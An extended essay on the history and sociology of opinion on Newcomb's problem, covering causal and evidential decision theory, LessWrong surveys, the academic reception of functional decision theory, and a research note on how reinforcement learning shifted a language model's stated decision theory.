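By the early 1980s there were several versions of CDT. Lewis's version uses "dependency hypotheses", each of which is a full account of how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. If *K* is such a hypothesis, the value of an act *a* is the sum, over all of them, of

P(*K*) × V(*a* and *K*),

where V(*a* and *K*) is how good it would be to do *a* if *K* were true. In Newcomb's problem there are two relevant hypotheses: that the million is there whatever she does, and that it is missing whatever she does. Their probabilities are the *q* and 1 − *q* of the usual CDT calculation.

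Gallow's *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* shows that Lewis's version gives the same results as Stalnaker's formula on certain assumptions, chiefly that there is always a fact about what would happen if the agent chose each act. Skyrms preferred to avoid unanalysed counterfactuals, but he accepted the other versions once he had defined counterfactuals in his own way. Gallow also notes that the earliest versions hardly mention causation, and that later authors introduced the name "causal decision theory". Lewis used it as the title of an article in 1981, and Skyrms did the same in 1982. The common name meant that philosophers could treat several similar proposals as a single school.

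When people working separately reach the same theory, that is usually evidence that something other than mutual influence led them to it. Most of these philosophers were not working separately, since Stalnaker wrote to Lewis and Lewis built on Gibbard and Harper. Spohn is a better example. He wrote his 1976 version in German and says that it was neglected, although it was very close to one that Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour published in English in 1994. Language and connections therefore seem to have affected whose work people read, but the similarity between the two versions suggests that people could reach the theory without belonging to the right circle.

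But Spohn, like Stalnaker, was a two-boxer. Philosophers who start from two-boxing and want a formula that counts only what an act would bring about have few formulas to choose from. Their agreement is some evidence that CDT is the natural theory for a two-boxer, but much weaker evidence that taking two boxes is right.

### Colleagues, editors and students

The founders of CDT appear in the record mainly as colleagues and correspondents. Gibbard and Harper particularly thanked Jeffrey, Isaac Levi, Barry O'Neill and Howard Sobel, who developed his own version of CDT. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), based on a talk at a conference in Pittsburgh in November 1978, Lewis thanked Stalnaker and three others.

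The founders of CDT also helped to decide what other people read. Harper and Stalnaker edited the collection *Ifs* with Glenn Pearce, and included both Stalnaker's letter and Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and two kinds of expected utility*. Gibbard's publication list records a revised version of the article in a 1985 anthology on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. A Cambridge University Press anthology also includes the article, in a part headed "Causal decision theory". No part has "evidential decision theory" in its title, although the first covers the foundations of Bayesian decision theory, the broader tradition to which Jeffrey's theory belongs. A student who relied on such collections would have met the case for CDT early. But editors also reprint articles because they think they are good, so the reprints don't show that CDT spread because of its founders' connections.

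The next generation took up the theory at several universities. Brad Armendt wrote his dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), at the University of Illinois at Chicago, where Skyrms had taught. *Newcomb Decision Problems and Causal Decision Theory* (1984), a Stanford dissertation, favored dominance reasoning and treated Newcomb's problem as a counterexample to Jeffrey's theory. Joyce earned his doctorate at Michigan, where Gibbard taught, and he and Gibbard later co-wrote a survey of CDT.

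Joyce's book *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999) consolidated CDT. Skyrms credits Armendt and Joyce with proving *representation theorems* for the theory. Such a theorem shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain rules can be described as maximizing expected utility for some probabilities and values. Jeffrey's version of EDT already had one, and Armendt wrote that a similar foundation would put CDT on an equal footing with its competitors. The new theorems removed a technical reason for preferring EDT, which may have mattered to specialists. They could not show whether to take one box or both, because both theories now had such a theorem.

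There are at least two plausible lines from founder to student, at Chicago and Michigan, but they do not show that the teachers passed on their opinions. Joyce may have gone to Michigan because he already liked the theory, or the arguments he met there may have persuaded him. To find out, we would need to know what students thought when they arrived and what became of the founders' students who disagreed. A list of dissertations with CDT in the title would leave out students who disagreed and wrote about something else.

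Lewis's correspondence might fill some of the gaps. He kept copies of almost every letter he sent, and the University of Manchester's *The David Lewis papers* describes about 16,000 pages of letters exchanged with about 1,000 philosophers. Nobody appears to have searched them for evidence of how opinion on Newcomb's problem spread.

### Evidentialists who took two boxes

Jeffrey, who created evidential decision theory, did not defend one-boxing. Skyrms recalls that Jeffrey thought CDT gave the right answer. Spohn, citing works from 1983, 1988 and 1996, reports that Jeffrey changed his mind several times, but these changes were largely about how to accommodate Newcomb's problem.

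In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey added a requirement that a decision be *ratifiable*. An agent should imagine having finally decided on an act, and check whether carrying it out would still look best to her. Her decision is evidence about the prediction, so she uses the probabilities she would have after making it. With a 99% accurate predictor, the values are:

| Having decided on | Value of then taking one box | Value of then taking both |
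|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable, because someone who has decided on one box would do better to take both. Jeffrey thus reached the causal answer without putting causation into his theory. Late in life, he came to doubt that Newcomb's problem was a genuine decision problem.

His colleagues could certainly have influenced him. He had discussed the problem with Gibbard and Harper by the mid-1970s, and in 1974 he had moved to Princeton, where Lewis taught. But he spent years trying to get their answer from his own theory, when he could have agreed with them by adopting theirs. This suggests that he found the case for two boxes convincing and the case for building causation into decision theory much less so. We would also expect this of someone protecting his own theory from a counterexample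 that his colleagues took seriously.

Eells, the other prominent defender of EDT at the time, also argued that it recommends two boxes. The abstract of Eells (1982) presents his book as a response to a "powerful attack" by Lewis and Skyrms. Jeffrey's and Eells's positions help explain how two-boxing could become so common, since a student could side with them against Lewis and still learn from them to take both boxes.

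### Two philosophers who moved away from two-boxing

*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright 2008) lists three times Nozick wrote about the problem: in 1969, in 1974 and in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993). By 1993 he no longer wanted to choose between the two principles. He noticed that people who take one box tend to switch when the guaranteed sum is close to a million, and people who take two tend to when it is tiny. Neither switch makes sense for someone wholly committed to one principle, so he concluded that people are not fully confident in either. He proposed evaluating each act by a weighted sum of its causal and evidential expected utilities, plus a term for what the act symbolizes.

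Leaving out the symbolic term, suppose that an agent gives the causal value a weight of *w* and the evidential value a weight of 1 − *w*. In the standard problem, EDT favours one box by $979,000 and CDT favours two by $1,000. She should take one box if

(1 − *w*) × $979,000 > *w* × $1,000,

that is, unless *w* is above about 99.9%. Now suppose that she weights the theories equally and the guaranteed sum is *T* dollars. EDT favours one box by $980,000 − *T*, and CDT favours two by *T*, so she switches to two boxes when *T* passes $490,000. Nozick's mixture therefore explains why the amounts should matter, but it also turns almost anyone with a slight doubt about CDT into a one-boxer in the standard case.

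An argument explains Nozick's change of view better than any known social tie does. He gave a reason that was not in his first article, and he reached a position that neither camp held. It may have helped that by then he was famous for his political philosophy and did not depend on decision theorists for his reputation.

Spohn also moved to one-boxing against the prevailing view around him. He describes an "overwhelming" impression among decision theorists that some version of CDT is correct, and a general feeling that the topic was "fought out". He first presented his argument in April 2003 at the University of California, Irvine, where Skyrms taught. He was dissatisfied with the standard reply to rich one-boxers before he had a theory that justified taking one box. Stalnaker had also started with a strong reaction and then found a theory to justify it, but he favored taking both boxes.

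Of these three, only Jeffrey ended closer to the causal theorists, and he never fully joined them. If pressure to conform were strong among established specialists, we might expect more movement towards the majority. But three people are too few to show a pattern, and all three were well known when they published their new views. Published changes of mind would also miss doctoral students who adopted a supervisor's opinion before publishing anything.

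### The one-boxing minority

Terence Horgan defended one-boxing in the United States in 1981 and was still arguing for it in 2015. Huw Price argued against CDT in the 1980s while working in Australia. Arif Ahmed, at Cambridge, has written a book against CDT and an article, *Causal Decision Theory is false*, about a case in which the theory recommends a bet the agent is certain to lose. *Two-boxing is irrational* also comes from a British university, Nottingham.

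Price later held a chair at Cambridge, so for some years he and Ahmed, two of the best-known critics of CDT, worked in the same place. This is the nearest thing to a cluster of critics, but Price had formed his view long before they became colleagues. Cambridge has also produced causal theorists, including Adam Bales, whose 2017 doctoral dissertation there defended CDT. According to Spencer, the volume of essays that Ahmed edited in 2018 includes contributions from both Stalnaker and Joyce.

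The critics' arguments also differ more than we would expect if they had learned their views from a common source. Horgan interprets the relevant counterfactuals differently from Lewis, Price questions the causal theorists' conception of causation, and Eells relied on the agent's self-knowledge to defend EDT. The versions of CDT closely resemble one another, which makes influence more plausible, and the letters and acknowledgements confirm that its founders were in contact.

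### Is causal decision theory an orthodoxy?

In 1981, Lewis still considered the matter unsettled. He had hoped to show that even one-boxers must admit that a predictor could reward irrationality, so their wealth would not show that one-boxing is rational. He concluded that they could consistently deny that a predictor could do this, and called the result a "standoff". A few years later, Armendt described causal decision theory as "philosophically the most adequate rational decision theory now available".

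More recent descriptions of CDT's standing vary. Spohn comes closest to calling it an orthodoxy, but he had some reason to exaggerate the agreement because he was arguing against the usual view of what CDT recommends. *Richness and rationality* (2018) calls CDT only "one of our most prominent theories of rational choice", and Spencer treats causalism and evidentialism as the two leading approaches. These last two descriptions fit the surveys better, since about a fifth of specialists favored taking one box in 2020.

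Spohn also doubts that there was much of a conversion. He assumes that decision theorists had been causal decision theorists all along, including the statistician Leonard Savage, whose *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) shaped the subject. Savage assigned probabilities to states of the world and used the same probabilities for every act. If the states are "the million is there" and "the million is not there", his method favours two boxes. If they are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", it favours one, by the same margin as EDT. Skyrms therefore says that Savage's theory can be viewed as causal "given the right reading". Savage's followers may have been causal theorists without knowing it, but they did not need to choose between the two readings until Newcomb's problem, where the readings give different answers.

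Citation patterns could show whether causal theorists mostly read one another, but no citation study of philosophy seems to examine decision theory separately. Total citation counts are a poor substitute. In one index, Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* has 770 citations and Gibbard and Harper's article has 213, but Jeffrey's book covers far more than Newcomb's problem, and many who cite it on that problem do so to disagree.

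### Newcomb University

*Newcomb University*, a short play by Elga (2020), makes fun of how the field looks to an outsider. Elga, who teaches at Princeton, is part of the debate himself and also wrote "Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist". Fusco (2023), replying on behalf of CDT, writes that she aims for "absolution", and Gallow refers to the theory's "founding fathers" and "sacred texts". Decision theorists evidently find it funny to treat CDT as a church, but these jokes don't show that they accept the theory out of deference.

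In the first scene, Professor Causey shows a potential donor, Ms. Neutra, around a building with unusual electrical outlets. Each outlet predicts whether a passer-by will touch it. If it predicts that she will, it shocks her either way, but the shock is slightly worse if she doesn't touch it. If it predicts that she won't, it plays a pleasant melody if she touches it and does nothing if she doesn't. Touching is better whatever the outlet predicted, so Causey touches every outlet he passes. He is shocked each time, while people who leave the outlets alone are unharmed. He explains that most of the freshmen are irrational and keep their fingers out because they "haven't had the benefit of my Advanced Causal Decision Theory course yet".

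The joke assumes that students arrive with the equivalent of a one-boxing instinct and that the course trains them out of it. Elga would hardly have written the line if his colleagues found this idea absurd, but he offers no evidence that real courses have this effect, and he says that none of the characters is based on a real person.

Evidentialists fare no better in an example where Professor Evidentia wants to give Neutra a painful shock for Neutra's own good. A device predicted whether Evidentia would do it, and if it predicted that she would refrain, it gave Neutra 20 shocks last week. Evidentia expects Neutra's total to be one shock if she gives the shock and 20 if she refrains, even though giving it can only add to however many Neutra has already had. When Neutra tries to tell her what happened last week, Evidentia covers her ears, because knowing would remove her reason to give the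 shock.

Neutra thinks both professors are irrational. The professors reply that many decision theorists would defend one of them, but almost none would condemn both, because the two cases have the same structure. Elga agrees that the structure is the same, but he suspects that the details of the stories mislead our intuitions in at least one case. He wants defenders of each theory to explain why the opposing intuition is so tempting.

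Neutra reasons like a one-boxer about the outlets and like a two-boxer about the stun gun. If many students start out as she does, training might work mainly by teaching them to treat the two cases alike. Each student would have to give up one of their first reactions, and a teacher could influence which one by choosing which case to discuss first.

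## Why did the rationalist community settle on one-boxing?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder and its one prominent teacher, argued for one-boxing before the site existed. The obvious explanation for the site's one-boxing majority is that readers followed him, but some may have been one-boxers when they arrived, and others may have found his arguments convincing on their merits. Surveys of the site limit how much each explanation can account for.

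### The LessWrong surveys

Volunteers ran ten surveys of LessWrong's readers between 2009 and 2023. Those of 2012 and 2013 give these figures on Newcomb's problem:

| | 2012 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| One box | 726 (61.4%) | 1,036 (63.3%) |
| Two boxes | 78 (6.6%) | 119 (7.3%) |
| Not sure | 53 (4.5%) | 103 (6.3%) |
| Did not understand (in 2013, or preferred not to answer) | 86 (7.3%) | 92 (5.6%) |
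| No answer | 240 (20.3%) | 287 (17.5%) |
| One-boxers among those who chose a side | 90.3% | 89.7% |

Among respondents who chose a side, the share of one-boxers fell by 0.6 percentage points, well within the margin of error. The samples overlap, since 39% of the 2013 respondents had taken an earlier survey. The 2023 survey had no question about Newcomb's problem, so these figures are poor evidence of what the community thinks now.

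The rationalists' nine-to-one majority for one-boxing is further from lay opinion than the specialists' majority for two-boxing. The table below shows how large a training or selection effect would have to be to produce the rationalists' majority by itself, given three possible starting levels of support for one-boxing, taken from polls and experiments on people without training.

| Starting point | One-boxers at the start | Two-boxers who would have to switch | Or: how many times likelier one-boxers would have to be to join or stay |
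|---|---|---|---|
| Veritasium's audience | 67% | 70% | 4.5 |
| Philosophy undergraduates, 2009 | 53% | 79% | 8 |
| Greene and colleagues' second experiment | 34% | 85% | 18 |

The corresponding figures for the specialists' majority of 2009, measured against the same undergraduates, were only 44% and 2.7 times. Whatever moved opinion on LessWrong was therefore stronger than whatever moved it in academic decision theory, unless the site attracted people who already leaned heavily towards one-boxing.

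### From an essay to a research programme

Yudkowsky made his case in January 2008 in "Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality", an essay on the blog Overcoming Bias, from which LessWrong grew. His predictor, a superintelligence called Omega, had been right in all 100 observed cases. He argued that rationality should be judged by whether it wins. In his view, someone who sees that one-boxers leave with a million should revise her idea of what is rational until it recommends their choice, rather than envy them for being irrational.

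The essay quoted at length from Joyce's defence of two-boxing, so readers saw a leading causal theorist's reply to the complaint that two-boxers end up poor. But the essay went on to reject his position. Many philosophy students had similarly first encountered one-boxing through Nozick, who rejected it.

Yudkowsky then needed a theory that recommended one-boxing but didn't share EDT's advice on the smoking lesion. He called his attempt timeless decision theory (TDT). In 2009 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote on LessWrong, proposed updateless decision theory (UDT). UDT treats the world as a program that runs the agent's decision procedure, and recommends whichever output of that procedure would give the best result for the whole program. The agent also chooses her responses to possible observations without first ruling out the worlds that her actual observations exclude.

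A reply to Shulman in *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* distinguishes the theories by the problems each one suits. CDT does best where an agent's payoff depends only on her physical act. TDT also covers cases where the payoff depends on the decision her algorithm produces in the situation she actually faces. UDT adds cases where the payoff depends on what she would have done in a situation she never faces. For example, a driver will rescue a hitchhiker from the desert only if he predicts that she will pay him once they reach town. If he predicts that she won't, he leaves her there because of what she would have done in town, even though she never reaches it.

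The same thread shows that Yudkowsky's followers did not simply adopt his theory. One participant wrote that most people working on decision theory at LessWrong had spent the past few years on variations of UDT, while Yudkowsky was busy with other projects. Another was disappointed that the two groups had communicated so little. When a commenter described UDT as dividing the agent from the rest of the world, several people who had worked on it objected that it did not.

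Rationalists did agree on one-boxing, and they used it as a test that any acceptable theory had to pass. Causal decision theory began similarly, when Stalnaker had an intuition in favour of two-boxing and looked for a formula that would recommend it. Both communities had their answer before they had a finished theory, so the theory's technical merits cannot be what first persuaded them.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, turned this work into a research programme on how an advanced AI should make decisions. It planned a workshop on decision theory for September 2013, partly to sort out the differences between TDT and UDT. In 2017 Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT) as a successor to both theories.

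### Did readers follow Yudkowsky?

Some of Shulman's readers attributed it to Yudkowsky's influence. One wrote that most of them took one box because Yudkowsky promoted it, and added "That's it." When asked for evidence, someone defending this view conceded that it was only a plausible guess. Another commenter divided the idea into several hypotheses: LessWrong readers might have met stronger arguments for one-boxing than most philosophers had, they might be copying a high-status person, or they might have absorbed a belief that one-boxing makes you a better person.

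If deference were the main cause, we would expect readers to follow Yudkowsky on other questions too, but they often did not. He had argued at length that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is correct, and one of Shulman's commenters cited it as another example of his influence. But the median respondent in 2013 gave it only a 50% chance of being true. Yudkowsky also advocates cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. The median respondent gave it a 10% chance of working, and 4% of respondents had signed up.

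A closer comparison is his thought experiment about whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people each to get a speck of dust in the eye. Yudkowsky prefers the torture because he thinks enough tiny harms add up to more than one enormous harm. A commenter on *2012 survey results* was surprised that more respondents preferred the dust specks. As in Newcomb's problem, a calculation conflicts with a strong intuition, but Yudkowsky's support for the calculation did not produce a majority for it.

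His advocacy may have worked better on Newcomb's problem because fewer people argued back, given the one-sided posts that Shulman described. Shulman also suspected that readers' lack of philosophical training mattered, since training seemed to go with two-boxing. One-boxing was also connected to the site's idea of what rationality is for. One commenter explained the one-boxing majority by citing the slogan that rationalists should win and an essay by Yudkowsky that tells readers to aim every action at its goal. Someone who accepts those principles may see two-boxing as a failure to live by them.

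Individual accounts suggest that LessWrong converted some readers to one-boxing, while others already favored it. One commenter thought two-boxing was obviously correct until he read LessWrong. Another had first encountered the problem elsewhere and already thought one-boxing was obvious. That commenter suspected that the site's readers are self-selected, because the people who stay are those for whom Yudkowsky's way of thinking "clicked".

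### What the 2013 totals can exclude

These explanations predict different patterns. If the site converts people, newcomers should answer much as the public does, and one-boxing should increase with exposure. If two-boxers never join, newcomers should already be mostly one-boxers. If two-boxers join but leave, newcomers should be more divided than people who have stayed for years, even if nobody changes their mind.

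The published results for 2013 do not break down the answers to Newcomb's problem by group, but only 119 respondents took two boxes. The last column shows the lowest share of one-boxers each group could have had if all 119 two-boxers belonged to it and its members chose a side as often as everyone else.

| Group in 2013 | Share of respondents | Lowest possible share of one-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Did not work in or study computing | 60% | 83% |
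| Had never posted or commented | 49% | 79% |
| Had not taken an earlier survey | 48% | 79% |
| Did not report reading at least half of the Sequences | 44% | 77% |
| Had found the community within the past year | About 25% | 59% |

Survey respondents who had read less than half of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, still took one box by at least three to one. Most had presumably picked up some of the site's opinions elsewhere, but people did not need to study the essays closely to favor one-boxing. Fear of disapproval from other users was not necessary either, since the survey was anonymous and respondents who had never posted also overwhelmingly took one box.

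The figure for newcomers is the least secure. They probably skipped the question more often than other respondents, which would lower the figure, possibly by a lot. The figure is also a limit rather than an estimate, and if newcomers resembled everyone else, about 90% of them were one-boxers. In that case, few people would have been left for the site to convert after their first year, though some could have read a few essays and been persuaded within that year.

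Selection could have begun before people reached the site. About a quarter of the 2013 respondents came from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction, and another 17% had been readers since the days of Overcoming Bias. People who enjoy hundreds of pages of his reasoning may be more likely than others to find one-boxing natural. They had also spent a long time reading a persuasive author, so even their views on arrival would not show what they thought before discovering him.

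*2012 survey results* measures respondents' exposure to the community with a single score that combines reading of the Sequences, time in the community, use of the site, karma (the points users receive for popular contributions) and attendance at meetups. It then compares how the most and least exposed thirds of respondents answered questions about common biases. The same comparison for Newcomb's problem would show whether one-boxing rises with exposure, although a rise could come from either persuasion or two-boxers leaving.

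One of Shulman's commenters compared LessWrong with a university department that has a leading advocate of some theory. We expect such a department to have more supporters of the theory than others do. Its members may have heard unusually good arguments for the theory, opponents may have gone to other universities, or junior members may be imitating a senior one. The commenter thought we should accept the same mixture of causes for LessWrong as for the department. The comparison is fair, and it applies equally to Michigan or Chicago in the early years of CDT.

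### Programs that read each other

Shulman guessed that new graduate students would move towards one-boxing if they read the computer science literature on *program equilibrium*, which covers programs that play games after reading each other's code. In the simplest example, a program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Two copies of it therefore cooperate, but if someone rewrites one copy to defect, the other defects too because their code no longer matches.

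Someone who thinks about such programs gets used to the idea that others can see a decision before anyone acts on it. But the example does not require rejecting CDT. The programmer's choice of code causally affects what the opponent reads, so CDT also recommends the cooperative program. The reader needs a further step to conclude that an agent already facing the boxes should choose as though she were still writing her code.

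Several commenters said that thinking about machines had influenced them. One had considered Newcomb's problem a contrived trick for punishing CDT until he began to think about AI systems that could simulate him accurately. Another cited an online rock-paper-scissors program that guessed his move about two times in three. With a predictor that good, EDT values one-boxing at about $667,000 and two-boxing at about $334,000. (Another reader promptly played the program 20 times and won five rounds, lost four and tied eleven.)

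Familiarity with machines would explain the gap between the groups if philosophers took two boxes because they doubted that anyone could predict them, but there is some evidence against this. One commenter believed that one-boxers consider themselves predictable and two-boxers do not, but a two-boxer answered that he considered himself quite predictable too. In the survey of philosophers, two-boxers were also somewhat more likely than one-boxers to think that the mind is wholly physical.

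Shulman himself doubted that the computer science literature could turn a majority of almost three to one for two-boxing into a majority of nine to one for one-boxing, even among new graduate students. The survey totals support him, because at least 83% of the LessWrong respondents outside computing who chose a side were probably one-boxers.

### Acting on uncertainty between theories

A person can think that CDT is probably right and still take one box, because the million is so much larger than the guaranteed $1,000. Shulman developed this idea in an earlier post, *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem*. If LessWrong readers were answering "what would you do?" and philosophers were answering "which theory is right?", they could disagree about theory much less than their answers suggest.

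The threshold works as it did for Ninan's small doubt about causation. If the predictor is infallible, the agent should take one box whenever her confidence that some one-boxing theory is correct exceeds the guaranteed amount divided by the prize. At the standard ratio of 1,000 to 1, a confidence of 0.1% is enough. Someone who is 10% confident should take one box whenever the ratio is above 10 to 1. (This assumes that gains under rival theories can be compared on one scale, which not everyone accepts.)

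Shulman used this to test whether one-boxers on LessWrong were mostly causal theorists hedging their bets. He asked readers for the lowest payoff ratio at which they would take one box. Someone who would do so at 1.25 to 1 must be at least 80% confident in one-boxing. According to his summary, 77% of respondents were at least that confident, so most of them were not causal theorists hedging.

The test was weak, as Shulman said. The voters were whoever happened to read the thread, and at one early point a single vote made up 8% of the total. At least five people said they would take one box at a ratio of 1 to 1, where they could not gain anything by doing so. Some may have meant that they would take one box at any ratio above that. Others defended the choice as a way to be predictable or to prove a point. One participant worried that people on the site might have come to applaud one-boxing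 even when the reason for it was gone. This is a small sign of the group loyalty that some of Shulman's commenters suspected.

Philosophers' answers are harder to reconcile with this calculation. In 2009, about 30% of the specialists who chose a side took one box. A specialist who gave one-boxing theories that much credence, out of respect for her colleagues, should take one box at any ratio above about 3.4 to 1. Specialists who would really take both boxes at 1,000 to 1 must be more than 99.9% sure that their one-boxing colleagues are wrong, or reject this way of handling uncertainty. Many may have just been reporting which theory they accept. Nobody seems to have asked them for the lowest ratio at which they would take one box, so uncertainty between theories may explain part of the gap, even though it explains little of the one-boxing majority on LessWrong.

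### How academic philosophers received FDT

One of Shulman's commenters suggested in 2013 that philosophers took two boxes mainly because two-boxing followed from the only good technical theory available. Nobody had yet written up the rival theory properly. The commenter said the field might "experience a large conversion" once someone did, which would show that philosophers had no other important motives for two-boxing.

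The predicted conversion has not happened. Yudkowsky and Soares's paper appeared in 2017, and in 2020 about three-quarters of specialists still favored two-boxing. The prediction has not decisively failed, since three years is a short time in philosophy and the survey did not ask about FDT. But it was too generous to the theory, because it assumed that only hidden motives could keep specialists from being persuaded by a good write-up, when they might read the paper carefully and disagree with it.

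Wolfgang Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He recommended major revisions, but the paper had already been through one round and the editors rejected it. Schwarz thought that it made a significant point, but that it was not clear enough, did not place itself correctly in the existing literature and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments.

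One of Schwarz's examples is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Most people who take both boxes see $1,000 and an empty box, while most who take one see the million and leave the $1,000 behind. Schwarz considers it rational to take both, since the agent can see that she will be $1,000 richer. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares disagree because they judge rationality by how well a pattern of behaviour serves the agent who has it. Schwarz accepts that one-boxers do better, which makes them rational by that standard, but he denies that it makes their choice rational. A referee who rejects the standard will find many of the paper's examples unpersuasive, however well it presents them.

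William MacAskill, a philosopher then at Oxford, published "A Critique of Functional Decision Theory" on LessWrong in 2019. In his best-known case, an agent must take one of two boxes. The right-hand box costs her $100. The left-hand box is free, but she knows it contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes it. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there after predicting that she would take the right-hand box. FDT recommends the left-hand box, because agents who would take it almost never find a bomb inside. MacAskill considers this plainly wrong for an agent who knows that the bomb is there. Defenders of FDT replied that a good procedure can do badly in such an improbable situation if it saves $100 in nearly every other case.

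MacAskill also doubted that there is always a fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. Two machines may go through the same steps while their users interpret the symbols differently. To apply FDT, we need to know whether the machines count as computing the same function. This objection does not depend on intuitions about bombs or boxes, and it applies to FDT but not to one-boxing in general. An evidential theorist could accept both of MacAskill's objections and still take one box.

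These exchanges show that the communities were in contact. As early as 2013, a commenter on *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* mentioned having half-written a paper with MacAskill on the same idea before they discovered that Nozick had already considered it. Shulman thought LessWrong had lacked an academic philosopher arguing against its prevailing view, and MacAskill's critique partly filled that gap. Without a later survey that included the question, we cannot tell whether the critique changed readers' minds.

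### Publication norms or the quality of the case?

Publication norms probably delayed FDT's reception. Its originators worked outside universities and mostly wrote for LessWrong. When one participant in Shulman's thread complained of poor communication, another replied that they had been "Posting all our work on LW". Most academic philosophers would not have looked there, and they get little credit for answering blog posts. A supervisor or academic co-author could also have helped address two of Schwarz's complaints, about clarity and the existing literature.

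Later events fit this explanation. Ben Levinstein, an academic philosopher, joined Soares to write "Cheating Death in Damascus". The *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's most prestigious journals, published it in 2020. The title comes from a puzzle about a man in Damascus who learns that Death will come for him tomorrow in whichever city Death has predicted he will be in. He can stay, or pay to travel to Aleppo. Under CDT, he should stay if he expects to go to Aleppo, and go if he expects to stay. Under FDT, the prediction depends on his decision procedure, so he should expect to meet Death in either city and stay in Damascus to save the fare.

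That article shows that a top journal would publish a defence of FDT. Journals will also publish attacks on CDT by people with ties to the rationalist community. In 2021, the computer scientists Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer published "Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists" in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Oesterheld had worked on decision theory at a research institute whose approach was close to LessWrong's.

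In their main example, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each and lets the buyer take at most one. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. At least one box must contain $3, so a causal theorist has to think that one of them is at least 50% likely to be full. By the theorist's calculation, that box is worth at least $1.50, so she should buy it. But three-quarters of buyers find their box empty, so buyers lose 25 cents on average.

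Journals publish such work, so it is hard to argue that a norm against one-boxing or against outsiders has kept FDT out. A better explanation of why few specialists have adopted FDT is that it is unfinished. Yudkowsky and Soares concede a technical gap in the theory, and MacAskill's doubt about algorithms concerns the same foundations. Specialists who learned CDT first may well judge these gaps more severely than the gaps in their own theory. But a neutral reader could also reasonably wait for a fuller theory, especially since one-boxers already have a precise one in EDT.

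### AI researchers

LessWrong's readers are a poor proxy for AI researchers. In the 2013 survey, only 47 of the 1,636 respondents (2.9%) worked on AI or studied it, and another 107 were in other areas of academic computer science. The share in AI had risen to 15.6% by 2023, but that year's survey did not include Newcomb's problem. Even if all 47 had one-boxed in 2013, that would be weak evidence about AI researchers in general, because these respondents had chosen to read a site where opinion strongly favored one-boxing.

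Newcomb's problem may hardly come up for most AI researchers. In "Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments" (2021), James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Oesterheld and Joar Skalse noted that Newcomb-style problems were largely absent from the literature on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. They also found that a large class of such systems can settle only on choices that are ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, which in the standard problem means two-boxing. A researcher can build these systems without having a view on Newcomb's problem, and the systems would not necessarily behave as LessWrong recommends.

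By contrast, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a research note on language models from 2026, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as their preferred theory in all 100 trials. When the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 did not choose CDT, it also favoured theories from LessWrong over EDT. These answers depend on the text the models learned from and on later training by their developers, so they are not independent expert opinions. The note does not separate the two influences.

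The note's main experiment shows how an incentive can change which decision theory a model says is correct, without any new argument. The researchers trained Kimi on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. For each problem, they generated a group of answers, scored each answer against the others, and reinforced those that scored above average. If a share *k* of the other answers cooperate, cooperating earns 2*k* − 1 points and defecting earns 2*k*. Defecting therefore always earns one point more, even though each answer earns one point if all cooperate and nothing if all defect. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked directly.

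Mentioning LessWrong also affected Kimi's answers. One test question stated that one-boxing was about nine times as popular as two-boxing in the 2013 survey, and asked whether Kimi agreed more with EDT or CDT. In one answer before the training, Kimi treated the majority as evidence for EDT, reasoning that the group was sophisticated and had thought about the issue. After training, Kimi answered in 18 of 20 trials that cooperating with a copy of oneself is irrational. But when asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma, it answered no in all 20.

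## Can the arguments alone explain the division?

Perhaps people disagree about Newcomb's problem simply because it is hard. On this explanation, dominance and Jeffrey's version of expected utility both look sound but recommend different acts, and thoughtful people differ over which principle to give up. Nozick's friends and students divided almost evenly, as we would expect if the two principles seem about equally compelling.

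Both sides restrict dominance to cases where the state of the world doesn't depend on the act, which is why a student can't use dominance to argue against revising for an exam. But they disagree about which kind of dependence matters. As Greene (2018) explains in *Success-First Decision Theories*, causal theorists require the states to be causally independent of the act, while evidential theorists require them to be evidentially independent. The contents of the opaque box are causally but not evidentially independent of the choice. Two people can therefore agree on every fact in the story, make no mistake in logic, and still choose differently.

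### If two-boxers are right, why are they poor?

Joyce's version of the story has no boxes and resembles the game show in the experiments on lay people. A psychologist offers you $1,000. If she expected you to refuse, she has already put a million dollars in your bank account. Refusing now only leaves you $1,000 poorer than accepting would.

One-boxers reply by pointing to the results. In a passage quoted in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?* (Weatherson 2024), Ahmed and Price argue that one-boxers do better on average and that everyone can see this in advance, so CDT recommends an option that will foreseeably do worse. A reader commenting on the blog post *Solving Newcomb's problem with (possibly non) expected utility theory* (2016) thought the problem hard in theory but "blindingly obvious in practice". The reader argued that plenty of people have already taken one box and got a million,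 so you should do the same and philosophize afterwards.

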